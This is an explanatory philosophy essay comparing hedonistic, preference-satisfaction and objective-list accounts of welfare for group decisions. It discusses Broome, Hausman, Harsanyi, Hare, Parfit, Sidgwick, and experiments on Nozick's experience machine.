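# Happiness or preferences: what should a group count when it judges which outcomes are good?

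## What could a group count when it judges an outcome good?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Families, towns, charities and governments appeal to it when they ask which outcome would be better for their people. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it is. Hedonists hold that it depends only on how a person's life feels to her. Others hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she feels better for it. People mostly want what they enjoy, so the two views often lead to the same choice. But they can also rank the options in opposite orders, and then a group has to know which view it is relying on.

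Welfare includes only what is good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of donating to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but may or may not be good for the donor. A group could also care about other kinds of value, such as beauty or justice.

A group commits itself to little by ranking outcomes according to how good they are for its members. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, breaks classical utilitarianism into four claims: one should do whatever has the best consequences, the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people, this goodness is the total of individual well-being, and a person's well-being is the excess of pleasure over pain in her life. Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. The group has accepted the second claim but has not yet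 taken a position on totals or pleasure.

### Feelings, wants and aims

On the hedonic view, how good an outcome is for people depends only on the pleasant and unpleasant experiences it gives them. Pleasant experiences can include reading Shakespeare and playing water polo as well as eating hamburgers. If two outcomes would feel exactly the same to everyone, a hedonist must say they are equally good for everyone.

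On the preference ground, an outcome is good for people to the extent that they prefer it. The word "satisfaction" can mean that a preference is fulfilled or that a person feels satisfied, and Broome thinks economists have sometimes confused the two. Suppose a woman wants her children to prosper after her death, and they do. Her preference is satisfied, but she feels no satisfaction because she is dead. On the preference ground in its plain form, the outcome was still better for her, but a hedonist would say it made no difference to her.

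"What people prefer" can mean several things. A stated preference is a ranking a person gives when asked, in a vote, a survey or a rating. A revealed preference is a ranking an observer infers from what the person chooses. An informed preference is the ranking the person would have with full information and sound reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes someone who wants to drink a glass of strong acid because he thinks it is beer. He would say he wants it, and he would pick it up, but with full information he would leave it alone. Cases like this explain why, on Broome's account, few authors defend actual preferences as the measure of well-being and most idealise them somehow. But nobody can observe an informed preference the way they can observe a vote or a purchase, so somebody has to estimate it on the person's behalf.

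A group might instead count intentions. An intention is the aim a person is pursuing, which a request or vote may express badly. Residents who vote for a new road because they want quieter streets don't get what they intended if the road brings more traffic. A group following their intention would keep the aim of quieter streets and correct only the means. Full information might also change the aim itself.

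Moral philosophers usually use intentions to judge acts rather than outcomes. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carol notices that the hamburger meat is rotten but does not want to buy more, so she feeds it to her children, hoping they will be fine. They fall ill. She did nothing wrong if only intended consequences matter, because she never meant to make them sick, but she did if foreseeable consequences matter. A group deciding whether to judge outcomes by intentions needs to ask instead whether it is good for people to get what they were aiming at.

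All these candidates tie welfare to what a person feels, wants or is trying to do. Objective-list theorists instead hold that certain things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some of these theorists, the perfectionists, say these things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Others appeal to basic needs, or deny that the things on the list need anything in common beyond making lives go better.

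In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three families (hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list). Most philosophers have used his division since, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. The obvious objection to objective-list theories is that they are élitist, because a list theorist may tell a contented hermit that he is missing out on friendship. Some theorists answer with a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. Others add autonomy to the list, or reply that a theory can be élitist and true.

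### A hundred people and three options

Suppose a group of sixty people and a group of forty have to choose together between options X, Y and Z. The invented numbers below show how strongly each person prefers each option and how happy each person would feel if it came about. Suppose also that a point means the same for everyone.

| Option | Preference, each of the sixty | Preference, each of the forty | Summed preference | Happiness, each of the sixty | Happiness, each of the forty | Summed happiness |
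|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 360 | 5 | 2 | 380 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 660 | 4 | 5 | 440 |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 280 | 6 | 7 | 640 |

Suppose a group of 100 people is choosing among three outcomes, X, Y and Z. X wins a majority vote, beating each of the others by sixty to forty. Y wins if the group adds up how strongly each person prefers each outcome, because moving from X to Y lowers the scores of sixty people by one point each and raises the scores of the other forty by nine points each. Z wins if the group adds up happiness, even though it is nobody's first choice.

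The conflict between Y and Z arises without any adding up, because each of the hundred people prefers Y to Z but would feel better under Z. Neither fact depends on an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Only the verdict that Y beats X on preference requires such a comparison, and that verdict is fairly sturdy. X would come out ahead only if a point for one of the forty were worth less than a sixth of a point for one of the sixty.

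If a hundred people all prefer the option that makes them less happy, their rankings don't show why. Perhaps they are wrong about how Z would feel. In that case they might switch to Z once they knew, and a group that went by informed preferences would then agree with the hedonist. Or perhaps they know how Z would feel and care more about something else, like the woman who cares how her children's lives go after she dies. Then more information wouldn't change their preference, and the group has to decide whether to count happiness or preferences.

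The table has no column for intentions because nobody can work them out from these numbers. If the sixty support X only as a means to something that Y would deliver better, a group that followed their aims would choose Y unanimously, but not if they want X for its own sake.

### What is good, what shows it, and how to decide

"People should get what they vote for" can mean at least three things. It may mean that an outcome is good for a person because it gives them what they want. It may mean that votes are good evidence of what is good for people, whatever that is. Or it may mean that voting is the right way for a group to make decisions. The first claim is about the criterion of a good outcome, the second is about the evidence for it, and the third is about the procedure for choosing. A person can accept one of them without the others.

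The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as part of welfare itself. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he denies that satisfying a preference contributes to welfare by itself, but defends economists who measure welfare through preferences. Hausman and McPherson had already argued in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that economists only need preferences to be evidence of welfare, and that they are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

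Gil Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions under which people's preferences are good evidence of their well-being. People must have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, be competent to judge what promotes their well-being, and be choosing for the sake of their own well-being. A smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her but keeps smoking from weakness of will fails the last condition. So does a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. Her choice is admirable, but it is poor evidence that going without lunch is good for her.

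Hausman argues that people can tell whether the conditions hold without first settling what welfare is, because they can rely on platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off and enjoyment makes them better off. Hersch replies that the same platitudes would equally support other kinds of evidence, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures on life expectancy. When these measures disagree, the appeal to evidence gives officials no reason to trust preferences over the rest. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) also finds the defence incomplete.

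Hersch's objection looks right. In the example, everyone prefers Y to Z but would feel better under Z, and calling preferences evidence does not help until someone says what they are evidence of. Not everybody has given up the stronger claim that welfare consists in satisfied informed preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* is a recent argument for it.

A criterion differs just as much from a decision procedure. Critics of utilitarianism used to object that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act before doing it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. Similarly, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. Bentham did not expect anyone to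 use his calculus of pleasures before every moral judgement.

Someone can hold that only happiness matters and still favour voting, as Bentham did. His *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* of 1817 called for a much wider franchise and annual elections by secret ballot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) recounts. He thought that people in power look after themselves, and that elections would limit the harm they did to everybody else. He did not think that a majority makes an outcome good by wanting it. His ally James Mill argued similarly for democracy in 1820. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The use of democracy* gives his two premises: actions are right in so far as they promote the general happiness, and everyone pursues their own interest.

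Someone who judges outcomes by preferences may still object to majority voting, since an ordinary ballot doesn't record how strongly voters want something. In the example, the vote selects X, which does much worse than Y on summed preference and comes last on summed happiness. Both those who count preferences and those who count happiness would call X a mistake. They might still keep the vote if the alternative were to let someone who claims to know the totals decide for everyone.

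A group can also have reasons to follow people's preferences that have nothing to do with their welfare. Hersch mentions the idea that an elected government ought to enact the will of the people. A citizen who accepts it can think that the voters have chosen something bad for themselves and that the government must still do it. For the same reason, a theory of welfare does not by itself justify interfering in people's lives. A person could hold a thoroughly élitist view of the good life and still reject all such interference, and on some readings John Stuart Mill came close to this.

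### From pleasure to preference, and partly back

Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gave "utility" its classical sense, the tendency of a thing to produce benefit or happiness. He understood happiness in terms of pleasure and pain, which he measured chiefly by their intensity and duration. He seems to have assumed that these were quantities one could add up within a life and compare across lives. His earlier formula, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is a slightly misleading summary of this view, because the total favours a minority when its members stand to lose much more than the majority stands to gain.

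William Stanley Jevons carried Bentham's ideas into economics in the 1870s and expressed his theory in terms of pleasure and pain. Economists dropped that vocabulary in the early twentieth century. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto was among those who rebuilt the theory of choice on people's rankings of options, which didn't require knowing how much pleasure each option gives. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no test could compare the size of one person's satisfaction with another's. Broome says economists made the change because the new theory was neater and because they believed they could observe preferences but not pleasure.

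That second reason concerns evidence. It does not show that getting what one prefers makes a life go well, just as the difficulty of measuring pain does not show that pain is harmless. But economists who later turned to moral questions kept the language of preference and, with it, adopted a new criterion of welfare. Many of them also concluded that preferences give no basis for comparing one person with another, so they stopped adding up welfare across people. They were left with the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if at least one person prefers it and no one prefers the other. Broome calls this a weak and "fairly useless" moral theory because such near-unanimity is rare. In the example, the principle rules out Z, the option under which everybody would feel best, and gives no way to choose between X and Y.

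Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) reopened the question in *Back to Bentham?* by distinguishing decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An economist who judged by his choices would wrongly conclude that the toasters are equally good for him, because his choices don't reflect the pain of the shock.

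Kahneman and his colleagues argued that researchers can measure experienced utility, and that people with ordinary memories make choices that fail to maximise it. They did not endorse Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain are the sovereign masters of human action, and they confined their analysis to situations in which a "separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant standard. A psychologist can show that people's choices leave them feeling worse than they might, but the hedonist still has to argue for the value judgement that would make those choices bad for them.

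## Why count only how people's lives feel?

Hedonists hold that pleasant experiences are good for people and unpleasant ones bad, which few people dispute. More controversially, they hold that everything else affects welfare only through these experiences. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a scientist's life go better, so long as it does this by causing pleasure or something similar. This view about welfare is different from psychological hedonism, the view that people only ever pursue pleasure. Someone can reject psychological hedonism and still hold that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people.

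### What pleasure is and how it adds up

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a feeling that warm baths, jokes and finished crosswords have in common, though it is hard to find such a feeling by looking for it. Others think experiences count as pleasures because of the person's attitude to them. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in the two texts reprinted as *The Experience Machine* (1974 and 1989), counted a feeling as pleasurable if the person wants it at least partly for its own felt qualities. He accepted the awkward result that a masochist who wants pain for how it feels finds the pain pleasurable. Fred Feldman goes further and treats pleasure as an attitude to states of affairs, so a father can take pleasure in his daughter's exam results without having any particular sensation.

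On an attitude view, pleasure involves something like wanting, so hedonism moves closer to the preference ground. The two still differ on Nozick's definition, because the wanting must be directed at a feeling. The woman who wants her children to prosper after her death does not want a feeling. Feldman also considers giving a pleasure less weight when the person is pleased about something false. Two lives that feel exactly alike could then differ in value, so such a theory would not fit the hedonic ground even if it were called hedonism.

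The usual way to add up pleasure uses Bentham's two chief dimensions, intensity and duration. Let h(t) be how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with zero for neutral moments and negative numbers for unpleasant ones. The value to her of her life from time 0 to time T is the area under the curve, ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt. When the intensity is constant, this is intensity times duration. Two hours at 3 are worth 6, as much as one hour at 6, and an hour of pain at −4 cancels two-thirds of either. The sum makes sense only if neutral experience is a real zero and an experience rated 6 is really twice as pleasant as one rated 3.

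Nozick objected to judging a life by adding up its happiness. Suppose happiness rises steadily in one life and falls in another, but the total is the same. Most people would prefer the rising life, for themselves or their children, and would even give up a little total happiness to get it. A hedonist can reply that rising lives usually contain more hope and falling ones more dread, so people who imagine the two lives are not holding the totals equal. But if the totals are equal after hope and dread are counted, a hedonist who adds up moments has to say that the order makes no difference.

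### From experience to welfare

Parfit described a traveller who meets a sick stranger on a train and comes to want her to recover. She does recover, but he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery made his life go better. A natural explanation is that it never affected his experience. Philosophers call the principle behind this explanation the experience requirement, which holds that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Another explanation is that the stranger's health was not part of the traveller's own life. Someone who prefers that explanation can still say that a man is worse off if his wife secretly despises him.

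Even if we grant the requirement, the argument for hedonism needs the further premise that experiences are good or bad for people only in so far as they are pleasant or unpleasant. Some theorists accept that only mental states matter but reject this premise. They hold, for instance, that people benefit from believing they are getting what they want. The requirement also sets a condition for benefiting without determining how large the benefit is. A woman might gain nothing from a marriage she felt nothing about, yet gain more from a marriage she enjoys if her husband really loves her.

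A more direct argument starts from the experience of pain. Someone with a burnt hand feels that the pain is bad, without having to infer it from the consequences. Enjoyment seems good in the same way. Hedonists add that nobody experiences the value of knowledge or achievement this directly, so there is less reason to believe in it. The premise about pain is about as secure as anything in ethics, but the conclusion that only feelings count needs much more support. Someone may not know in this immediate way that friendship is good in itself, yet have no reason to think that it isn't.

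People can also want something without liking it. Brian Tomasik (2006) notes in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that wanting and liking appear to depend on different brain systems. A person with electrodes in his brain may want the stimulation without enjoying it, and an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives her pleasure. If getting the drug does her no good, then satisfying a want is not good in itself. Tomasik replies, in defense of preferences, that addicts usually wish they did not have the craving, so a second want opposes the first.

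That reply fails for another of his cases, a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. Torture strengthens the desire and gives the pig no enjoyment. Someone who counts actual preferences has to say that the torture is good for the pig, and someone who counts idealised ones has to explain why better information would remove the desire. Cases like this seriously weaken the simple preference view, but they don't establish hedonism, because satisfying a desire could be worthless when it brings no enjoyment even if enjoyment is not the only thing of worth.

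Infants and most animals cannot vote, answer a survey or say what they would choose with better information. Hedonists need no special rule to count them, since a baby's pain is bad for the baby in the same way an adult's pain is bad for the adult. Tomasik answers that a mouse in pain has an interest in the pain stopping even if it cannot form the thought, and that anyone who counts preferences can count implicit ones too. This would include mice, but an implicit wish is hard to tell apart from the pain itself, and it is unclear what a mouse would want after sound reasoning. In practice, a group would be judging by the mouse's feelings even if it claimed to count preferences.

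Even for animals, Nozick thought nobody could yet claim that only their experiences limit what people may do to them. Someone would first have to work out what matters to people besides their experiences, and show that it does not apply to animals.

### Sidgwick's argument and its revival

Henry Sidgwick gave the most careful classical argument for hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that nothing is good in itself apart from conscious life, so that beauty, for example, would have no value if nobody could ever contemplate it. Within conscious life, he distinguished how experience feels from the mind's relations to things beyond it, such as knowing a truth or acting freely. He thought that people who value those relations could, on calm reflection, justify doing so only by the happiness that results for someone. He added that common sense praises such things roughly in proportion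 to the happiness they produce, and that without happiness as a common measure we have no evident way to weigh them against each other.

The argument for counting only how lives feel depends mostly on the appeal to calm reflection, but many people reflect calmly and still think it is better to know the truth about their lives. The convenience of a common measure is no reason to think that everything good comes down to one quantity.

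Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Singer had changed his mind, having defended preference utilitarianism for decades, most prominently in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He had reached that earlier position from R. M. Hare's theory that moral judgements are prescriptions, not statements of fact. The theory requires anyone who makes a moral judgement to be willing to prescribe it from the position of everyone it affects. Imagining oneself in each position means taking on that person's preferences, so the theory leads naturally to satisfying preferences as far as possible.

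Singer later came to think, largely under Parfit's influence, that there are objective truths about what people have reason to want. If so, people's preferences can be mistaken even when they have the facts right. Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, though he knows how much the agony will hurt. He has no false beliefs to correct, yet it is hard to believe that the agony is better for him. The case is a serious problem for counting preferences, but it does not decide between hedonism and an objective list that includes freedom from pain, so Singer also needed something like Sidgwick's argument for hedonism.

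Sidgwick found it rational to pursue one's own greatest happiness and equally rational to pursue everyone's, and he could not show that either aim should take priority over the other. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, used an evolutionary argument to try to settle this "dualism of practical reason" in favour of impartiality. Sharon Street had argued that natural selection shaped people's values to help them survive and reproduce, so it would be a coincidence if those values matched an objective moral truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer used this argument against egoism and against favouring one's own kin, both of which selection would encourage. They exempted the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Selection would hardly have favoured equal concern for distant strangers, so they thought people must reach that principle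 by reasoning.

That argument is about whose good counts and doesn't settle what the good is. A hedonist can extend it, using the same reasoning against other things that people consider good besides pleasure. Creatures that cared about their friends, their status and what their surroundings were really like would have left more descendants than creatures that cared only about feeling good. So people would think these things matter in themselves whether or not they do.

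But pleasure and pain are clearly products of natural selection. Animals that hated injury and enjoyed food outlived those that did not. If an evolutionary origin discredits a conviction, then the conviction that suffering is bad seems to be discredited too. A hedonist may answer that selection explains why burns hurt, but that people know the hurt is bad from feeling it, not from an instinct about value. This is a decent answer, but it also helps the egoist. A burnt person knows most vividly that her pain is bad for her. If evolution does not discredit that knowledge, it is unclear why it should discredit her belief that she has a special reason to avoid her own pain.

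So the evolutionary argument either also applies to suffering or is much weaker against partiality. Either way, it can only remove a reason for believing in other goods. If people would have valued knowledge whether or not it was valuable, the fact that they value it is poor evidence of its value, but it isn't evidence that knowledge is worthless. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds the case for utilitarian reasons more stable than the case for egoistic ones. He also discusses disagreement between equally competent thinkers, and argues for a more sceptical view.

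### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would come out every two years to choose her next experiences, though in his 1989 version she would plug in for life. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them. Nozick told readers to ignore any brief distress before plugging in and the question of who would service the machines.

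Nozick expected people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people did not make. Nozick then added a transformation machine, which would turn users into whatever sort of person they wished, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He thought that something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

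The argument against hedonism has three steps:

1. If only experiences affected welfare, life in the machine would be at least as good for a person as any real life.
2. Most reasonable people would rather not plug in.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

The third step is an inference to the best explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this step would be invalid if it treated the majority's preference as proof that reality is valuable, because people can value things they have no need to value.

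Nozick wrote that connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters, so he was not arguing for counting preferences. The machine is awkward for those who do count them, since some people want to plug in and, on that view, would be better off inside. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment presupposes the preference account and so cannot test any theory of welfare. That seems too strong, because if preferences are evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, then a refusal to plug in can count against hedonism, provided that people refuse under the right conditions.

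### What happens when researchers change the machine

Most people, including most philosophers, refuse Nozick's offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) put it to 79 people, and 16 per cent would plug in. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, edited by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, and 1,642 of them answered the question about the machine. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13 per cent of those who answered would enter or leaned that way, 77 per cent would not, and 10 per cent gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors later wondered whether they should have asked if entering is rational. The wording matters because a philosopher might stay out for her children's sake while thinking that the machine would be better for her.

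People also find it hard to accept the case as described. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers do better and found that they were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the case.

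The most discussed explanation for people's reluctance to plug into Nozick's machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. Only about one in ten did, though random allocation should have left about half of them with the item they liked less. The same bias could affect answers about the machine, because plugging in means giving up the whole of a familiar life.

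To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) told undergraduates that they were already in a machine by mistake. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), they could stay connected and forget the conversation, or "go back to your real life". The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose real life when he told them nothing about it, 13 per cent when it meant a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people hold on to the life they know, virtual or not. Each condition had only 24 people, as Weijers (2018) points out in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

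The Monaco result is a problem for both sides, because people who cared most about either reality or pleasure should have left the machine. Rowland (2017) also objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the case only reverses the bias, since the familiar life is now the one in the machine.

In a 2014 study, Weijers tried to balance the status quo between machine and reality. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in each and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Respondents had to say which life would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else, and 55 per cent chose the machine, about 40 points more than for Nozick's version. Weijers attributed 16 of those points to removing other distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias is real but accounts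 for less than a third of the shift.

| Survey | Number asked | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 | Plug in oneself, Nozick's version | 16% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,642 | Enter oneself (philosophers) | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Stay in; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Stay in; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Stay in; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
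| Weijers, 2014 | 82 | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 | Plug in oneself, revised wording | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 | The same, with family and friends all in their own machines | 68% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

Weijers's later surveys suggest that people may also prefer to stay where they are because of their family and friends. He asked American adults recruited online what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent accepted a permanent place in a machine. When he added that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines, the figure rose to 68 per cent. Basil Smith had argued that De Brigard's students were not biased, and that it is rational to hold on to things of value such as the people one knows. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, leaves open whether this wish is a bias.

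Smith's reading gives hedonists little support. The machine in these surveys provides enhanced versions of the user's favourite people and far more enjoyable experiences than real life. If she still chooses her real friends, and does so for her own sake, as the question requires, she is giving up pleasure for something else.

Rowland noticed that even the Boris result is compatible with rejecting hedonism. Someone may think that reality is good for people but that a much more pleasant life is better still. De Brigard's figures fit this, since far more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. So Rowland rewrote the case to make Boris equally happy either way. Of 81 respondents, 73 chose the real life for him. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Status quo bias cannot explain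 the result, because Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and both options would give him a new life.

Hedonists have two replies. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in their book that moral views affect people's judgements about equally pleasant lives, since a real life contributes something to the world and a simulated one does not. Rowland told his respondents to ignore Boris's family and society, but people may not be able to do that on request. The second reply is that respondents can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, treat as a flaw in the design. Nobody should be completely certain of hedonism, so if the pleasure is the same, even someone who is 99 per cent sure of it has a reason to pick reality in case it is false.

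Rowland also offered no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe mistake. But he asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that the choice made no difference. Most respondents wrote that reality matters in itself, which suggests that they were not choosing it just to be safe.

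## Why count what people want instead?

People want real friends and real success, not just the belief that they have them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi made this his main argument against judging lives by their happiness. He added that wants often come before pleasures. A sports fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win. Curious people look things up without first working out how much they will enjoy knowing. Parents may enjoy making sacrifices for their children, but they make them mainly for the children's sake.

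These observations count against psychological hedonism, but a hedonist about welfare can accept all of them. Harsanyi also remarks that basing one's life on false beliefs is dangerous, but that danger gives a hedonist a reason to care about the truth too. The case for preferences needs examples in which someone's life goes worse even though she never feels any difference.

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, collects several examples of people whose lives seem to go badly in ways they never discover. In one, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Judy spends thirty years building up an institution. It collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, but her friends hide the news from her. In another, from Thomas Nagel, a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but his wife hates him and his colleagues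 secretly ridicule him. Many people think both lives went worse than they seemed to. A hedonist has to deny this. Someone who counts preferences can explain it, because Judy wanted her work to last, the businessman wanted love, and neither got what they wanted.

An objective-list theorist can also explain why deception is bad for people, by putting love and achievement on the list. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, notes that preference theorists and objective-list theorists could agree about every case and still disagree about why. The preference theorist thinks that deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while the objective-list theorist thinks that they don't want it because it is bad for them. To decide between the two, we need to consider someone who doesn't want the thing in question. A man who sincerely doesn't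 care what his colleagues think of him seems to lose little if they despise him. It is harder to believe the same of a father who doesn't care whether his children love him. So the deception examples favour preference theories over hedonism, but don't clearly favour them over objective-list theories.

### Preference autonomy and the golden rule

Each person usually knows better than anyone else what is good for her. A woman choosing between two jobs knows her own tastes and plans, and she has more reason than any official to think the choice through. A hedonist can agree, and let her choose because she is the best judge of what she will enjoy. This is a reason to treat her preferences as good evidence of her welfare. It is also a slight reason to doubt that the two are the same, because if she can judge her own good well or badly, her good seems to be something other than what she already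 prefers.

Harsanyi made a stronger claim in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Under his principle of preference autonomy, when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but only in the sense that these wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. On this view, a doctor who tells a patient that he is making a mistake has to appeal to something he cares about, or would care about if he knew more. Harsanyi gave little argument for the principle except that it is hard to see what else could make a thing bad for someone, and a hedonist can answer that a thing is bad for someone if it causes them pain.

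In the same volume, R. M. Hare, whose theory Singer followed before turning to hedonism, derived a similar view from something like the golden rule. Someone making a moral judgement should do for each person what she would wish done for herself in exactly that person's situation. If her act affects several people, she imagines living through all their situations in random order, so that each counts equally. Imagining a person's situation includes taking on that person's desires, so a teetotaller choosing a present for a wine lover has to ask what she would want if she liked wine.

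Hare treated moral ideals in the same way. A person with a passionate ideal may count it as one desire among everybody's, but may not give it extra weight just because she is the one deciding. He also counted only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. He asked whether the theory needed desires at all or could use likings alone. He favoured desires because he thought that moral judgements are prescriptions and that desiring something means assenting to a prescription. Someone who doubts this account of moral language could follow the golden rule and still count only how people feel.

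The golden rule also concerns how to treat people, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. Suppose a sick woman wants the last dose of medicine to go to her sister. Anyone who imagines having her desires will want her sister to get it. That is a good reason to give it to the sister, but it does not show that the sick woman is better off without it.

### Mistaken wants

The obvious objection to counting preferences is that people sometimes want things because of mistaken beliefs. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but only medicine A would work. Harsanyi replies that Ron's welfare depends on his informed preference, which is for A.

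Even a well-informed person can have conflicting preferences. An addict may know exactly what a drug is doing to him, decide that he would be better off without it, and take it anyway when the urge comes. Harsanyi counted the considered judgement as the real preference, especially if the addict seeks medical help. He would also have accepted an equally careful decision to keep taking the drug. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly, and on Harsanyi's view that preference determined what was best for him. Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as those of a neurotic who compulsively washes his hands all day against what he really wants.

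But the more a theorist improves someone's preferences, the less they may have to do with her. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, points out that a perfectly rational version of a person might have quite different interests, so that getting what this version wants would leave the actual person indifferent or even upset her. Suppose a woman would want to hear only late string quartets if she knew everything about music. Tickets to a string quartet might still be a poor present for her now. A defender of informed preferences can ask instead what the better-informed woman would want for her actual self. Presumably she would pick a concert that her actual self would enjoy. This fixes the example, but someone choosing for another person's sake needs some idea of what is good for that person, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

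People can also keep strange preferences when they are fully informed. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers to count grass. Parfit adds someone whose informed preference is to cause as much pain as he can without getting caught. If informed preferences determine what is good for a person, these lives could be the best ones for the people who lead them. Sidgwick considered such a theory and, as Parfit reads him, rejected it to exclude cases like these. He concluded that a person's good is what that person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which adds a standard that does not come from the person's own wants.

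The example of the man who counts grass instead of doing mathematics is not a decisive objection to counting what people want, particularly if mathematics would make him miserable. The sadist's life is repellent, but perhaps only because it is terrible for everyone else. Harsanyi excluded sadistic, envious and malicious preferences from a group's total, even those people would keep if fully informed. He argued on moral grounds that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This limits what other people owe the sadist, but it doesn't show that his life is bad for him.

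### Wants about strangers

Parfit's traveller made no mistake in wanting the stranger on the train to recover, so counting only informed preferences still implies, implausibly, that her recovery benefited him. Parfit proposes counting only people's preferences about their own lives, a view he calls the Success Theory.

He illustrates it with an exile who can never hear from his children but wants their lives to go well. On the Success Theory, it is not bad for the exile if an avalanche kills one of them. But if the education he chose for another child has made that child unemployable, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it, because he wanted to be a successful parent, which is a preference about his own life. By the same reasoning, the woman who wants her children to prosper after her death gains from their prosperity only if it fulfils a wish about her own life, such as to have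 brought them up well.

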